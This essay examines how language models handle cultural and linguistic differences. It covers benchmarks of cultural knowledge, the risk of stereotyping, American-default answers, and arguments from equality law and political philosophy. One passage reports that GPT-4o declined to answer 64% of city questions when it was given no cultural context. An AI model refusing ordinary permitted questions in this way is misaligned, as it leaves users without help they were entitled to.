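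Naming the country brought seven of the eight models closer to the real scores overall. Among the models that started reasonably close, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most. Its total distance from the six countries fell from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 moved further away in five of six cases.

The strangest result was that naming France left the models further from French scores than naming no country at all. All eight ended up closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States. Naming a country can therefore change a model's answers without making them accurate. The exact distances may be unreliable, because 50 answers from one model are a poor substitute for answers from 50 people, and Hofstede's scores reduce each country to six numbers.

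Changing the language of the question seems to affect a model's values less. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used 281 statements from the debate website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". Two American and two Chinese models were asked in English and Chinese whether they agreed, and their answers were converted into scores on Hofstede's dimensions. Most scores didn't differ significantly between the languages. One exception was GPT-4.1's score for long-term orientation, which was 0.18 in English and 0.64 in Chinese on a scale from −2 to 2. CWI, however, found that models' political positions differed between Dutch and English, so the effect may depend on the questions and the languages.

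Negru and colleagues also conclude that models reflect the values of the country that developed them, but their evidence for this is weaker. Their main comparison between American and Chinese models used only statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the contrast. The same four models had also helped to label the statements. When the researchers used all the relevant statements, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of unequal power resembled that of the American models. Luther and Brown likewise found that two other DeepSeek models' scores differed from China's by more than 40 points per dimension when the prompts named no country.

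### Recognizing an answer and explaining it

A model can also choose the right answer about a culture without being able to explain it. Uzor and colleagues used community sources to write 296 questions about the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria with about 30 million speakers of their language, and native speakers checked the questions. One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. Eight models answered each question twice, first by choosing from four options and then by explaining the answer in a few sentences without the options. A native-speaking linguist graded the explanations for 59 of the questions.

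On those 59 questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, with 97.2% and 26.0%. None of the other six models gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

Some of the wrong options were probably too easy to rule out. For a proverb about sharing with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong option recommends strictly equal individual portions to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A model could reject that without having seen the proverb.

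Most models' explanations were about as inaccurate in English as in Igbo, so translation wasn't the main problem. Four models scored between 1.74 and 2.00 out of 2 for language quality but only 0.06 to 0.10 for accuracy, so fluent writing could also disguise the errors. The study relied on one grader and mostly older models, so it provides little evidence of how well the best current models know Igbo culture. It provides better evidence that multiple-choice scores can greatly overstate cultural knowledge.

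Uzor and colleagues also gave the models personas from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi. Multiple-choice accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points between the states. But the correct option was the same for both, so this test couldn't measure knowledge of regional differences.

### The stereotyping objection

A system that adapts to a group may stereotype its members. Manea and Libovický give the example of a system that depicts a region only through traditional imagery and ignores modern life there. GPT-4 made similar errors on BLEnD, where reviewers classed 48% of the wrong answers they examined about Ethiopia as stereotypical. For West Java, the model often answered food questions with "seblak", one of the region's most famous dishes, regardless of the question.

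*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) distinguishes flattening, any narrow representation of a culture, from stereotyping, which reduces the culture to specific stereotypical traits. A story generator flattens Turkish culture if it gives every Turkish character the same first name, and also stereotypes it if it makes them all carpet sellers.

This behaviour can increase a model's accuracy. Suppose 70% of a group prefer one answer and 30% prefer another, and a model's only information about a user is that they belong to the group. If it always gives the majority answer, it will be right for 70% of users but wrong for everyone in the minority. If it gives each answer as often as the group prefers it, it will match the user's preference only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58).

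*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this trade-off in seven models, including GPT-5.1, on questions from the World Values Survey. Giving the models each person's demographic profile made most of them more accurate, but pulled their answers towards the group's average. The best-performing models made members of a group answer far more alike than real people do, and within a model family, the effect was stronger in larger models. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) also reports that improving cultural alignment pushed models towards majority preferences and away from the views of marginalized groups.

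Models exaggerate group membership, which is consistent with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that they underestimate cultural differences. A model can make the average Algerian too similar to the average Saudi and also make all Algerians too similar to one another.

Creative writing shows the same narrowing. Veselovsky and colleagues had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts, with and without being told where the user lived. Naming the country made the stories more stereotypical and, in all five models compared, more alike. For GPT-4o, similarity rose only slightly, from 0.317 to 0.324 on a scale where identical texts score 1. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026) examined mathematics problems that models had adapted to different cultures. In all 21 combinations of language and model, adaptation reduced the variety of names, foods and other references. The average loss was about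 0.2 bits, roughly equivalent to choosing among seven equally common names instead of eight. This would hardly matter in one worksheet, but a widely used model could repeat the same choices in thousands.

The objection is weaker where a group shares a standard. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement partly because these are relatively safe to adapt, but still left Britain out of the questions on distance and room size because people there mix metric and imperial units. The objection is stronger for tastes, values and family life, where members of a group differ more. People also disagree about whether models should adapt their answers to moral questions at all. But a model that doesn't adapt still favors some group's habits in its default answers.

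### What the remedies cost

A model can ask the user for cultural context instead of guessing. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) found that models trained to ask questions adapted better on three cross-cultural benchmarks. But every question takes the user's time, and a model that won't proceed without more information can be useless. When Veselovsky and colleagues gave no cultural context, GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about cities and 32% about names.

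Asking users about their identity can also lead to the stereotyping it is meant to prevent. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) found that several popular chatbots gave racially stereotypical recommendations to users from four American racial groups, whether the users stated their identity or only hinted at it. The chatbots also did not disclose that identity had influenced the recommendations. A narrow question about the task, such as which country's tax rules apply, gives a model less basis for stereotyping than a question about ethnicity.

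Another remedy is to offer several answers. Giving a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit adds only a few words. But a list of emergency numbers could delay someone who needs an ambulance, and four culturally different responses to a family quarrel would leave the user to decide which one applies. A long list can also hide gaps in a model's knowledge. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to list many answers when it lacked information about a place.

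A model can instead describe the variation within a culture, for example that some families follow a custom strictly while others ignore it. This requires evidence about how people differ, which is expensive to collect and scarcest for the cultures that models describe least accurately. Even BLEnD usually has only five annotators per question, sometimes from the same part of a country. A model that describes less common customs may also score worse on tests that accept only the most common answer.

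Developers can try to preserve variety by adjusting the model's internal representations. Veselovsky and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's representations of questions with and without a phrase such as "I live in Turkey". They then added this difference to the representations while the model wrote its answer. This produced stories that were more varied and less stereotypical than those produced by naming the country in the prompt. But the method gave local answers less reliably. On questions that offered an American city and a local one, it raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80%, while naming the country raised it to 100%. A language model judged which stories were stereotypical, so the study doesn't show whether people from those cultures would agree.

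## The argument that both aims follow from equality

Language neutrality and cultural awareness can call for different answers to the same question, but Manea and Libovický hold that both "ultimately stem from the same ethical principles", namely equality, fairness and non-discrimination. On their account, neutrality treats languages equally by giving all users the same objective information. Awareness respects each user's context and avoids a one-size-fits-all approach that has marginalized non-Western perspectives. They make the claim in a single paragraph and don't spell out the reasoning, which might run like this:

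1. Everyone deserves equal respect.
2. Equal respect requires treating like cases alike.
3. Equal respect also requires treating relevantly different cases differently.
4. For a universal question, the user's language is not a relevant difference.
5. For a locale-dependent question, the user's cultural setting is a relevant difference.
6. Equality therefore supports both language neutrality and cultural awareness.

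A Korean speaker and a Greek speaker are like cases when they ask the question about body water. Someone in Madrid and someone in Mexico City are not like cases when they ask about emergency numbers, even if both ask in Spanish. The fourth and fifth premises don't contradict each other, because one is about language and the other is about setting.

### Two kinds of politics

The argument resembles one about citizenship that the philosopher Charles Taylor set out in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992). Older societies gave honor only to some people. Democracies replaced honor with dignity, which everyone has, and this led to a politics of equal dignity, in which all citizens have the same rights regardless of their differences. From the late eighteenth century, people also came to believe that each person has an original way of being human, an idea that the German writer Johann Gottfried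 Herder extended to whole peoples. On this view, ignoring someone's identity, or absorbing it into the majority's, harms that person. The result was a politics of difference, which may give groups different rights so that they can remain distinct. One of Taylor's examples is self-government for aboriginal peoples in Canada.

The politics of equal dignity and the politics of difference both start from equal respect. The premise of the politics of difference is universal too, since everyone has an identity that deserves recognition. But recognizing an identity means acknowledging what is particular to it, and supporters of equal dignity object that giving different groups different rights violates non-discrimination. Their opponents reply that difference-blind rules force people into a mold that doesn't fit them. They often add that the mold belongs to the dominant culture, so the rules discriminate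 against minorities, who are the only ones who have to change.

Taylor considers reconciling them by giving a disadvantaged group preference for jobs or university places until it can compete on equal terms, then returning to the old difference-blind rules. He finds this convincing where the facts support it, but it can't justify measures meant to preserve a group's distinctness permanently. Similarly, a developer of multilingual AI might spend extra money on Zulu until the model works as well in Zulu as in English, then treat the two languages alike. Localization has no such end point, because people in Spain and Mexico will still need different emergency numbers when the model is equally good in every language.

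The parallel is limited because Taylor's conflict is hard largely when people's identities are at stake, and dialing 112 is not part of anyone's identity. His account fits better where a model writes about family duties, religion or a nation's past.

### When equal treatment is discrimination

Courts have had to decide whether treating everyone the same can be discrimination. The leading European case is *Thlimmenos v. Greece* (2000), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. In 1983 a Greek military tribunal convicted Iakovos Thlimmenos, a Jehovah's Witness, of insubordination for refusing on religious grounds to wear a military uniform, and he spent two years in prison. In 1988 he came second among 60 candidates in an examination for 12 chartered accountant posts, but the profession's board refused to appoint him because Greek law barred anyone convicted of a serious crime.

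Greece argued that the law was neutral because it applied to everyone. Officials could not consider the reasons for a conviction, and the law would equally have excluded an Orthodox or Catholic Christian who had committed a serious crime. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this defence. It had previously found discrimination where states treated people in similar situations differently without an objective and reasonable justification. It now held that states also discriminate when, without such a justification, they "fail to treat differently persons whose situations are significantly different".

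The judges asked whether refusing to make an exception served a legitimate aim and, if so, whether it was proportionate. They accepted that a state may keep some offenders out of accountancy. But refusing to wear a uniform for religious reasons doesn't suggest dishonesty, and Thlimmenos had already served a prison sentence for it. The law left the board no choice, so the court blamed the state for not writing suitable exceptions into the rule.

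The United Nations Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination (CERD) took a similar position in *General Recommendation no. 32* (2009), on special measures such as affirmative action. CERD says that non-discrimination doesn't require uniform treatment when people's situations differ significantly, and that treating people equally when their situations are objectively different is "discrimination in effect". The University of San Francisco's *CERD adopts General Recommendation 32* notes that the committee's principle of equality covers the enjoyment of rights as well as equality before the law.

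These texts support the third premise, but they don't imply that every cultural difference calls for different treatment. The difference must be significant, and a good enough reason can justify ignoring it. The European rule also applies only where the facts touch on another right in the Convention. The Convention doesn't guarantee a right to enter a particular profession, but Thlimmenos could rely on the rule because his conviction arose from his religion. The judgment therefore provides a principle for the argument about AI but doesn't establish a legal claim against a chatbot's developer.

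### The same answer or the same rule

Greece discriminated even though it applied the same rule to everyone, so "treating people the same" evidently has several meanings. The political theorist Alan Patten separates them in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). He asks how a state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worthwhile. Neutrality could apply to the state's intentions, its policies or the effects of those policies.

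A state violates neutrality of justification when it adopts a policy because it judges one way of life better than another. Patten finds this standard too lenient. A government might make the majority's religion official because this would strengthen the state's authority, without holding any view on whether the religion is true. Its reason would be neutral, but it would clearly be favoring one religion.

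Neutrality of effects requires that policies leave no way of life more successful than its rivals, relative to some baseline. This standard is too strict, because almost every policy fails it. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers.

Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires policies to accommodate different ways of life equally. Suppose a town opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to form a team. The effects are unequal, but the town has treated both groups equally by giving them the same right to the field.

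The distinction helps in assessing the American defaults that Mor-Lan and colleagues found in models' answers. A developer who trains a model on translated English examples because they are cheap satisfies neutrality of justification, since the choice involves no judgment about whose culture is better. But the model may still accommodate Americans better than everyone else. Neutrality of effects would make the developer responsible for how much each language community gains from the model, which also depends on incomes and internet access. Neutrality of treatment is a more reasonable standard because it concerns what the developer provides.

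A town can treat its residents equally without giving them all the same services. Nearly everyone can use the same fire department, but some services suit only some people, so the town can be fair by building a skateboard park for one group and a swimming pool for another. Similarly, a multilingual AI can treat its users equally by giving them all the same figure for how much of the human body is water, while giving each user the emergency number that applies to them.

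Some notation makes the difference between the same answer and the same rule exact. Let *q* be a question, ℓ the language of the question and *c* the user's locale. Let *a*(*q*, ℓ, *c*) be the content of the system's answer, leaving aside its wording, and *r*(*q*, *c*) the right answer in that locale. A system gives everyone the same answer if

$$a(q,\ell,c) = a(q,\ell',c') \quad \text{for all } \ell, \ell', c, c'$$

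It applies the same rule to everyone, namely "give the answer that is right where the user is", if

$$a(q,\ell,c) = r(q,c) \quad \text{for all } \ell, c$$

For a universal question, *r* is the same in every locale, so a system that follows the rule also gives everyone the same answer. But for the emergency number, *r* is 112 in Spain and 911 in Mexico, so no system can both follow the rule and give everyone the same answer.

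| User | Same answer for everyone | Same rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish speaker in Madrid | 911 | 112 |
| English speaker in Madrid | 911 | 112 |
| Spanish speaker in Mexico City | 911 | 911 |
| English speaker in Chicago | 911 | 911 |

The two users in Madrid get the same answer under the rule even though they ask in different languages. Language appears on the left side of the second equation but not on the right, so the rule is neutral between languages but still adapts to place.

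Real systems make mistakes, so a developer also needs to know whether they follow the rule equally well in every language. Let *s*(ℓ) be the probability that a user who asks in language ℓ gets the right answer for their locale:

$$s(\ell) = \Pr\left[a(q,\ell,c) = r(q,c) \mid \ell\right]$$

A system localizes equally well across languages when *s*(ℓ) is the same for every language. This is true of a system that follows the rule perfectly, with *s*(ℓ) = 1 throughout, and of one that is right 90% of the time in each language. Suppose a system always answers "911", half its Spanish-speaking users live in Spain and half in Mexico, and all its English-speaking users live in the United States. Then *s* is 0.5 for Spanish and 1 for English, so the system serves Spanish speakers half as well even though it gives everyone the same answer.

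A single rule is fair only if it also takes account of the differences that matter, as the localizing rule does. "Give everyone the answer that is right in the United States" is a single rule too, as was the Greek ban on convicted accountants, but neither takes account of such differences.

Equal localization is also more demanding than Patten's neutrality of treatment, which compares what a state contributes rather than the results. He gives the example of a philanthropist who can either give two projects equal sums or give each what it needs to succeed equally. A developer who spent the same amount on Zulu and English would treat them equally by the first standard, but the model would probably still do worse in Zulu, which has far less text to learn from. Lister (2015), in *Neutrality as a Basis for Minority Cultural Rights*, questions whether equal sums are always equal treatment. If a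 philanthropist funds activities at two schools, and parents at one can easily raise the money themselves, giving both the same amount may not show equal concern for their pupils.

The distinction between answers and rules shows that the two aims are consistent in principle, but they can still conflict in practice. The rule depends on *c*, and users often don't say where they are. If the system has to guess the locale from the language, its answer depends on the language, and it may tell the English speaker in Madrid to dial 911. People also disagree about which questions, particularly moral ones, have one right answer everywhere. Because one set of parameters produces all the answers, training that makes a model more consistent on universal questions can make it worse at local ones.

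### Recognizing which differences matter

A system that follows the rule has to tell universal questions from locale-dependent ones. Researchers who study fairness between social groups face a similar problem with race, sex and religion. They use the term difference awareness for a model's ability to recognize when a difference between groups matters. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the compulsory draft in the United States, which applies to men but not to women, so a model that always treated the sexes alike would get the law wrong.

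A review of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks found that 32 favored models that ignore group differences. One of them measures discrimination by how much a model's chance of approving someone for a loan or a job varies with that person's age, sex or race. This is a sensible test for loans, but it can't detect when a model ignores differences it should take into account.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them the same in the other half. Four descriptive benchmarks test facts, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four are normative, with answers that depend on values. One question is who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, a member of the Lakota tribe or a white American.

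Each question offers one group, the other group, or "no difference". Where the groups do differ, let *A* be the number of times the model picks the right group, *B* the number of times it picks the wrong one, and *C* the number of times it sees no difference. Where the groups don't differ, let *D* and *E* be the numbers of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two measures are

$$\text{DiffAware} = \frac{A}{A+B+C}, \qquad \text{CtxtAware} = \frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

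DiffAware is the share of real differences that the model correctly identifies. CtxtAware falls when the model reports differences that don't exist. A model that identifies 600 of 1,000 real differences and reports 200 false ones scores 0.6 on DiffAware and 0.75 (600/800) on CtxtAware. A model that always distinguishes between the groups, and does so correctly whenever they differ, scores 1 on DiffAware but 0.5 on CtxtAware. Random guessing scores one third on both.

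In tests from late 2024, GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Across ten models, the more capable ones had higher CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. Telling models to avoid bias lowered DiffAware scores in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation changed their answer when asked to be fair. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences raised DiffAware scores but lowered CtxtAware scores. A general instruction to "be consistent across languages" or "be culturally sensitive" might well involve the same trade-off, though these experiments didn't test it.

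Newer models still have this weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that these models can recognize relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is easier. They first ask a model whether the situation warrants different treatment, then ask it for a decision. They tested this method on the four normative benchmarks with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi K2.6, and compared it with four other prompting methods. It gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations. It also beat simply giving the models definitions of the two principles in nearly every case, so the order of the steps seems to matter.

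Miao and colleagues found something similar with units of measurement. The best models chose units more reliably when they first worked out the user's background. Separating the two steps isn't always enough, though. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's answer to the first question, its final decision didn't always improve and sometimes got worse.

Developers can also train for this ability. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair by whether the difference matters to the task. Where it doesn't matter, a model should respond to both prompts, *x* and *x*′, in much the same way:

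$$p(H(Y)=h \mid x) \approx p(H(Y)=h \mid x')$$

Here *Y* is the response and *H*(*Y*) is its substance, including its recommendations, assumptions and tone. The wording may vary as long as each kind of advice *h* is about equally likely for both people.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce responses that a separate reward model scores highly, improved overall quality but widened the gaps between groups. The reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. Demir and colleagues reduced the gaps by also training on the difference in average reward between two versions of a prompt that differed in race or gender. They did this only where race or gender was irrelevant, and the models continued to adapt their responses where it was relevant. The same approach could in principle use pairs of prompts that differ in language,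 but they didn't try it. Someone would need to label which questions are universal, and the training provides no way to check those labels.

### Does equality settle which differences matter?

The legal scholar Peter Westen made a general version of this objection in his 1982 article "The Empty Idea of Equality". He argued that treating like cases alike requires a standard for which cases are alike, and that this standard already determines how to treat each case, so the appeal to equality adds nothing. For example, the rule "give people the number that will reach an ambulance" is enough to produce 112 in Madrid and 911 in Mexico City. Someone with a different standard could accept the second and third premises and reach an ugly conclusion, for instance that Zulu speakers are relevantly different because they bring in less revenue.

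One reply is that the purpose of a rule determines which differences are relevant to it. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned this way when it compared Thlimmenos's offence with what accountancy requires. Similarly, people ask for an emergency number to get help, and the number that will get it depends on where they are, not on the language they ask in. This reasoning works well when the purpose is obvious, but less well for a request such as "write a story about a wedding", where the user might want something familiar or something new. A purpose can also be unjust, so something besides equality has to rule out bad ones. Lister makes a related concession that we presumably need a theory of justice to work out which equalities matter.

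Equality does, however, add a comparison between people. Suppose a model gives correct medical advice to 99% of English speakers and 90% of Hausa speakers, and that 90% would be acceptable for a medical service. Hausa speakers could still complain that the developer had made less effort for them. Westen could answer that this complaint assumes a right to equal effort, which needs its own defence. His objection therefore shows that equality alone doesn't yield both aims. It doesn't refute the more modest claim that equal respect is compatible with both aims once we have independent reasons to think that location matters to some questions and language doesn't matter to others.

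### Are equal rules enough?

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the political philosopher Brian Barry held that fairness concerns the distribution of rights, resources and opportunities, and doesn't require special provision for cultures. According to Castiglione (2018), in *Beyond "basic liberal proceduralism"*, Barry objected to multicultural rights because any law burdens some group, so a burden alone doesn't make a law unfair. Watson (2016), in *Autonomy, Neutrality, and Justice*, lists Barry among the writers who deny that language policy as such raises questions of justice.

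For AI, this would mean a developer is fair if everyone can use the same model on the same terms. The user in Madrid can add "in Spain" to the question in a couple of seconds, and the developer doesn't have to guess anyone's culture.

Patten replies, as Castiglione reports it, that people are responsible for their choices only if they make them under fair conditions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money. If the auctioneer sells land only in large lots, people who want small plots are at a disadvantage even though they have as much money as everyone else. For the bidding to be fair, the auctioneer must first take into account what people want when dividing the land. Likewise, a model that defaults to an American setting gives everyone equal access to something already arranged around one group's needs.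 A Spaniard has to realize that the answer depends on the country and then specify it, which an American doesn't have to do.

Token prices are a clearer case. Companies may charge the same price per token in every language, but text in Odia takes five times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokenizer, so the same content costs more in Odia. Patten considers a state that taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in another at 25%. He counts this as unequal treatment even if the state has no view on which way of life is better and nobody changes their habits as a result. The Odia speaker is in much the same position as the person who pays 25%, although the tax is arbitrary and the developer may have had good technical reasons for its tokenizer.

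Barry's objection is more convincing for tastes. A user who wants recipes without meat, or stories set in Lagos, can say so, and it isn't obviously unfair that someone with an unusual preference has to state it. Castiglione notes that Rawls also held people responsible for their tastes but thought conceptions of the good deserved more accommodation. The boundary isn't always clear, since avoiding meat may be a taste for one person and a religious duty for another. Patten therefore gives extra weight to religion, family and culture, and thinks only a particularly compelling reason can justify unequal treatment in these areas.

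### Respect for people or for cultures

Another worry is about what deserves respect. In the politics of equal dignity, people deserve respect because of a capacity they all share, such as the ability to direct their lives by principles. Taylor observes that some advocates of difference go further and demand equal respect for what each culture has actually produced. He discusses a remark attributed to the novelist Saul Bellow, though he doesn't know whether Bellow said it: "When the Zulus produce a Tolstoy we will read him." Critics take the remark as a denial of human equality. But if considering whether one culture has achieved less than another denies equality, then respect requires judging every culture favorably before looking at the evidence.

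The argument for cultural awareness doesn't need this stronger demand. A system should give the Spanish emergency number because the user needs an ambulance, whatever anyone thinks of Spanish culture. If the reason for adapting is respect for the user, the argument can't justify imposing the adaptation on a user who refuses it, such as someone who has left a religion or dislikes the customs of their birthplace.

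Respect for current users also doesn't show that AI should help cultures survive indefinitely. Taylor raises this problem for the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who defends minority rights on the grounds that people need a secure culture to choose how to live. That may justify helping people who live in a threatened culture now, but it doesn't justify ensuring that the culture survives through future generations, which is what many French Canadians want. Watson is sceptical of policies to preserve languages, mostly because they interfere with people's freedom to choose which language to use. That concern hardly applies to a chatbot that writes good Igbo, since it doesn't force anyone to speak the language. A developer might have excellent reasons to build one, but they would include the value of the language itself as well as equality among users.

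### Whose standard is neutral?

Difference-blind principles face an accusation that Taylor calls the cruelest, that they are themselves the product of one culture, "a particularism masquerading as the universal". If so, the fourth premise is open to doubt, because a developer might mistake a local question for a universal one. Some questions do have the same answer in every country, such as what percentage of the human body is water, even if a model learned the answer from American textbooks. But someone who has lived in only one country may not notice that "When was the constitution signed?" assumes a particular constitution.

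Even researchers who work on this problem can't fully avoid it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that four of their eight benchmarks are specific to the United States and that the others probably reflect Western norms. A model that did well on these benchmarks would have learned when group differences matter to Americans, which may be a poor guide to when caste matters in India or religion matters in Lebanon.

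Patten offers a partial answer. He derives neutrality from a liberal value, that people should have a fair opportunity to pursue the life they actually want, and he admits that this value isn't neutral. A developer could similarly admit that equal respect is a moral commitment which some people reject, and defend it anyway. The developer could then no longer describe the result as simply free of bias.

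Removing every trace of a dominant culture wouldn't necessarily help either. Taylor mentions people in the Soviet Union who complained that communism had forced everyone, including Russians, into a mold that belonged to nobody. A chatbot could avoid favoring any country by telling all users to "call your local emergency number", which is correct everywhere but doesn't help someone who doesn't know the number.

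Users also disagree about what is fair. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, asked people how systems that suggest replies to English messages should respond to changes in names, parental roles, countries, dialect and style. Some wanted the replies to adapt, citing social norms, cultural differences or the wish to match how the other person writes. Others wanted the same replies for everyone. Their reasons included the belief that adaptation was unnecessary or too difficult for the systems to do well, worry about false assumptions, and prescriptive views about correct behaviour. Lucy and colleagues conclude that "fair" is an essentially contested term, with several definitions that can conflict.

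This disagreement doesn't refute the argument, since people can disagree about what equal respect requires without all being equally right. Several of the reasons for uniformity are practical. For example, someone who worries that a system will make false assumptions about users may not object to one that adapts to a country the user has named. Other reasons are matters of principle, and better technology won't remove them. A developer who cites "fairness" in support of either policy still has to explain which idea of fairness they mean.

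### A company is not a state

Most of the authorities for the argument concern governments. The European Convention binds states, and the Greek legislature enacted the accountancy ban. Patten says that governments have a fairness-based reason to be neutral that doesn't apply to individuals in the same way. Much of his case depends on taxation. If a town uses taxes to build a lacrosse stadium and nothing for anyone else, people who don't care for lacrosse have to pay for other people's enjoyment. A company can't tax anyone, and we don't usually think a publisher wrongs Koreans by publishing only Greek cookbooks.

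However, private organizations can have similar duties. Wang and colleagues base one of their legal questions on the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which requires employers to reasonably accommodate job applicants' religious practices. A shop that bans head coverings may apply the ban to an applicant's baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab. This applies the third premise to a business. But the duty exists because legislators created it for employment, where refusal can deprive someone of a livelihood, and it requires only reasonable accommodation.

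The case for similar duties on AI companies is strongest where users have few alternatives and much to lose. Hausa speakers with intermittent internet access, for example, can't simply switch from a small offline model to the much better commercial one that Oladimeji and colleagues tested. The case is weaker for a small firm that openly offers a recipe assistant in only two languages. Patten thinks other considerations can outweigh even a state's reason to be neutral, and a company could reasonably count the cost of supporting another language among them. A public health service that answers patients through a commercial chatbot can't use that defence as easily, because it has the state's duties to its patients no matter which company built the model.

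## Language as a clue to where the user lives

A system needs a user's location to give the answer for their locale. If the user doesn't mention it, a model can guess it from the language of the question. Most people who write in Korean live in South Korea, so a user who asks in Korean probably wants the South Korean answer. In the earlier notation, the right answer is *r*(*q*, *c*), but the model has to guess *c* from ℓ.

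Guessing a user's country from their language usually works for Japanese, which has one main country, but is much less reliable for French, which is an official language of 29. For some users, the language suggests the wrong country. A Chinese student in Boston may ask about health insurance in Chinese but need the American rules. Many people who learned English as a second language use it with chatbots by habit, and someone in Rotterdam who asks in English about parental leave needs Dutch law, not American law. Even native speakers can get an answer meant for another country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a report that accountants in Canada had to correct AI-generated tax advice based on American rules.

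### Whose rules a model assumes

Wang and Suresh tested which country's rules models assume when the user names none. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and legal protection against discrimination, and removed anything that would identify a country. Four American and three Chinese models answered each prompt in English and Chinese, under three sets of background instructions. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's rules each of the 2,520 answers used.

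With no added instructions, the American models used China's rules in 42.9% of their answers in Chinese and 0.4% of those in English. For the Chinese models, the figures were 61.7% and 7.8%. English was a weaker clue to location. The American models used American rules in 29.2% of their English answers, and most of the rest compared several countries or stayed general.

The models became less cautious when Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer. They used American rules in 74.5% of answers in English and China's rules in 53.3% of answers in Chinese. The Chinese models chose American rules for English prompts more often than the American models did (81.1% against 69.6%), so the default doesn't simply reflect the developer's home country. At most about 1% of answers in Chinese used the rules of a single place other than China or the United States, such as Singapore. The prompts were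 bare phrases, though, and real questions often contain more clues.

### Counting American answers

LocQA is the test on which Mor-Lan and colleagues found American answers in half of all non-English responses. It has 44 questions in 12 languages, on matters such as the retirement age, the shape of a stop sign and the start of the fiscal year. The key has an answer for each question in each of 49 locales, or 2,156 in all. Some answers are "not applicable", for instance when a country has never had a president. A country can appear under more than one language, as the United States does under English and Spanish.

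The annotators who translated the questions had to avoid words that would reveal the place. In Hebrew, for example, they used the general word for a parliament, because "Knesset" refers only to Israel's. The 32 models then answered each question in each language without further instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified which of the listed answers each response presented as correct. In a sample of 80 of its judgments, 92% matched those of human checkers.

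An American answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because other countries may share it. Mor-Lan and colleagues list the legal drinking age as 21 in both Indonesia and the United States, so "21" in reply to a question in Indonesian shows no bias. Their measure of US bias in a language *L* subtracts this overlap:

$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} I\big(A_{US} \in M(q,L)\big) - \frac{1}{|Q||C_L|}\sum_{q,\,c \in C_L} I\big(A_{US} = A(q,c)\big)$$

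*Q* is the set of questions, *C*<sub>L</sub> the set of locales that use language *L*, *M*(*q*, *L*) the model's response, *A*(*q*, *c*) the right answer in locale *c*, and *A*<sub>US</sub> the American answer to the same question. *I* is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The first term is the share of responses that contain the American answer. The second is how often that answer would be right for a locale picked at random from *C*<sub>L</sub>.

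If the American answer to a question in Spanish is right in 5 of the 20 Spanish-speaking locales, the expected share is 0.25. A response that includes the American answer scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 on that question, and one that leaves it out scores −0.25. Across the 11 languages other than English and all 32 models, the average share of responses that included the American answer was 0.50. The expected share was 0.26, and the difference of 0.24 is the US bias. Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

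The measure has a weakness, because it counts any response that includes the American answer, even as one item in a list. A reply in Spanish that correctly gives the emergency numbers for Spain, Mexico and Colombia contains "911" and so raises the score. Mor-Lan and colleagues therefore also sorted the responses by type:

| Type | What the response does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Gives the local answer and needlessly adds the American one | 17.5% |
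| Selection | Prefers an answer shared with the United States to other valid answers | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Replaces the local answer with the American one | 6.5% |
| Framing | Explains the local answer by comparison with the United States | 1.4% |

Intrusion occurs when someone asks in Korean for "my international phone code" and the model also lists the American code, which the user can ignore. Selection, such as answering "911" in Spanish, is harder to judge because the harm depends on who asked. Only erasure, such as giving the date of the American constitution in French, produces an answer that is wrong for every locale the test associates with the language. Most of the other American answers were valid overlap, as with the Indonesian drinking age.

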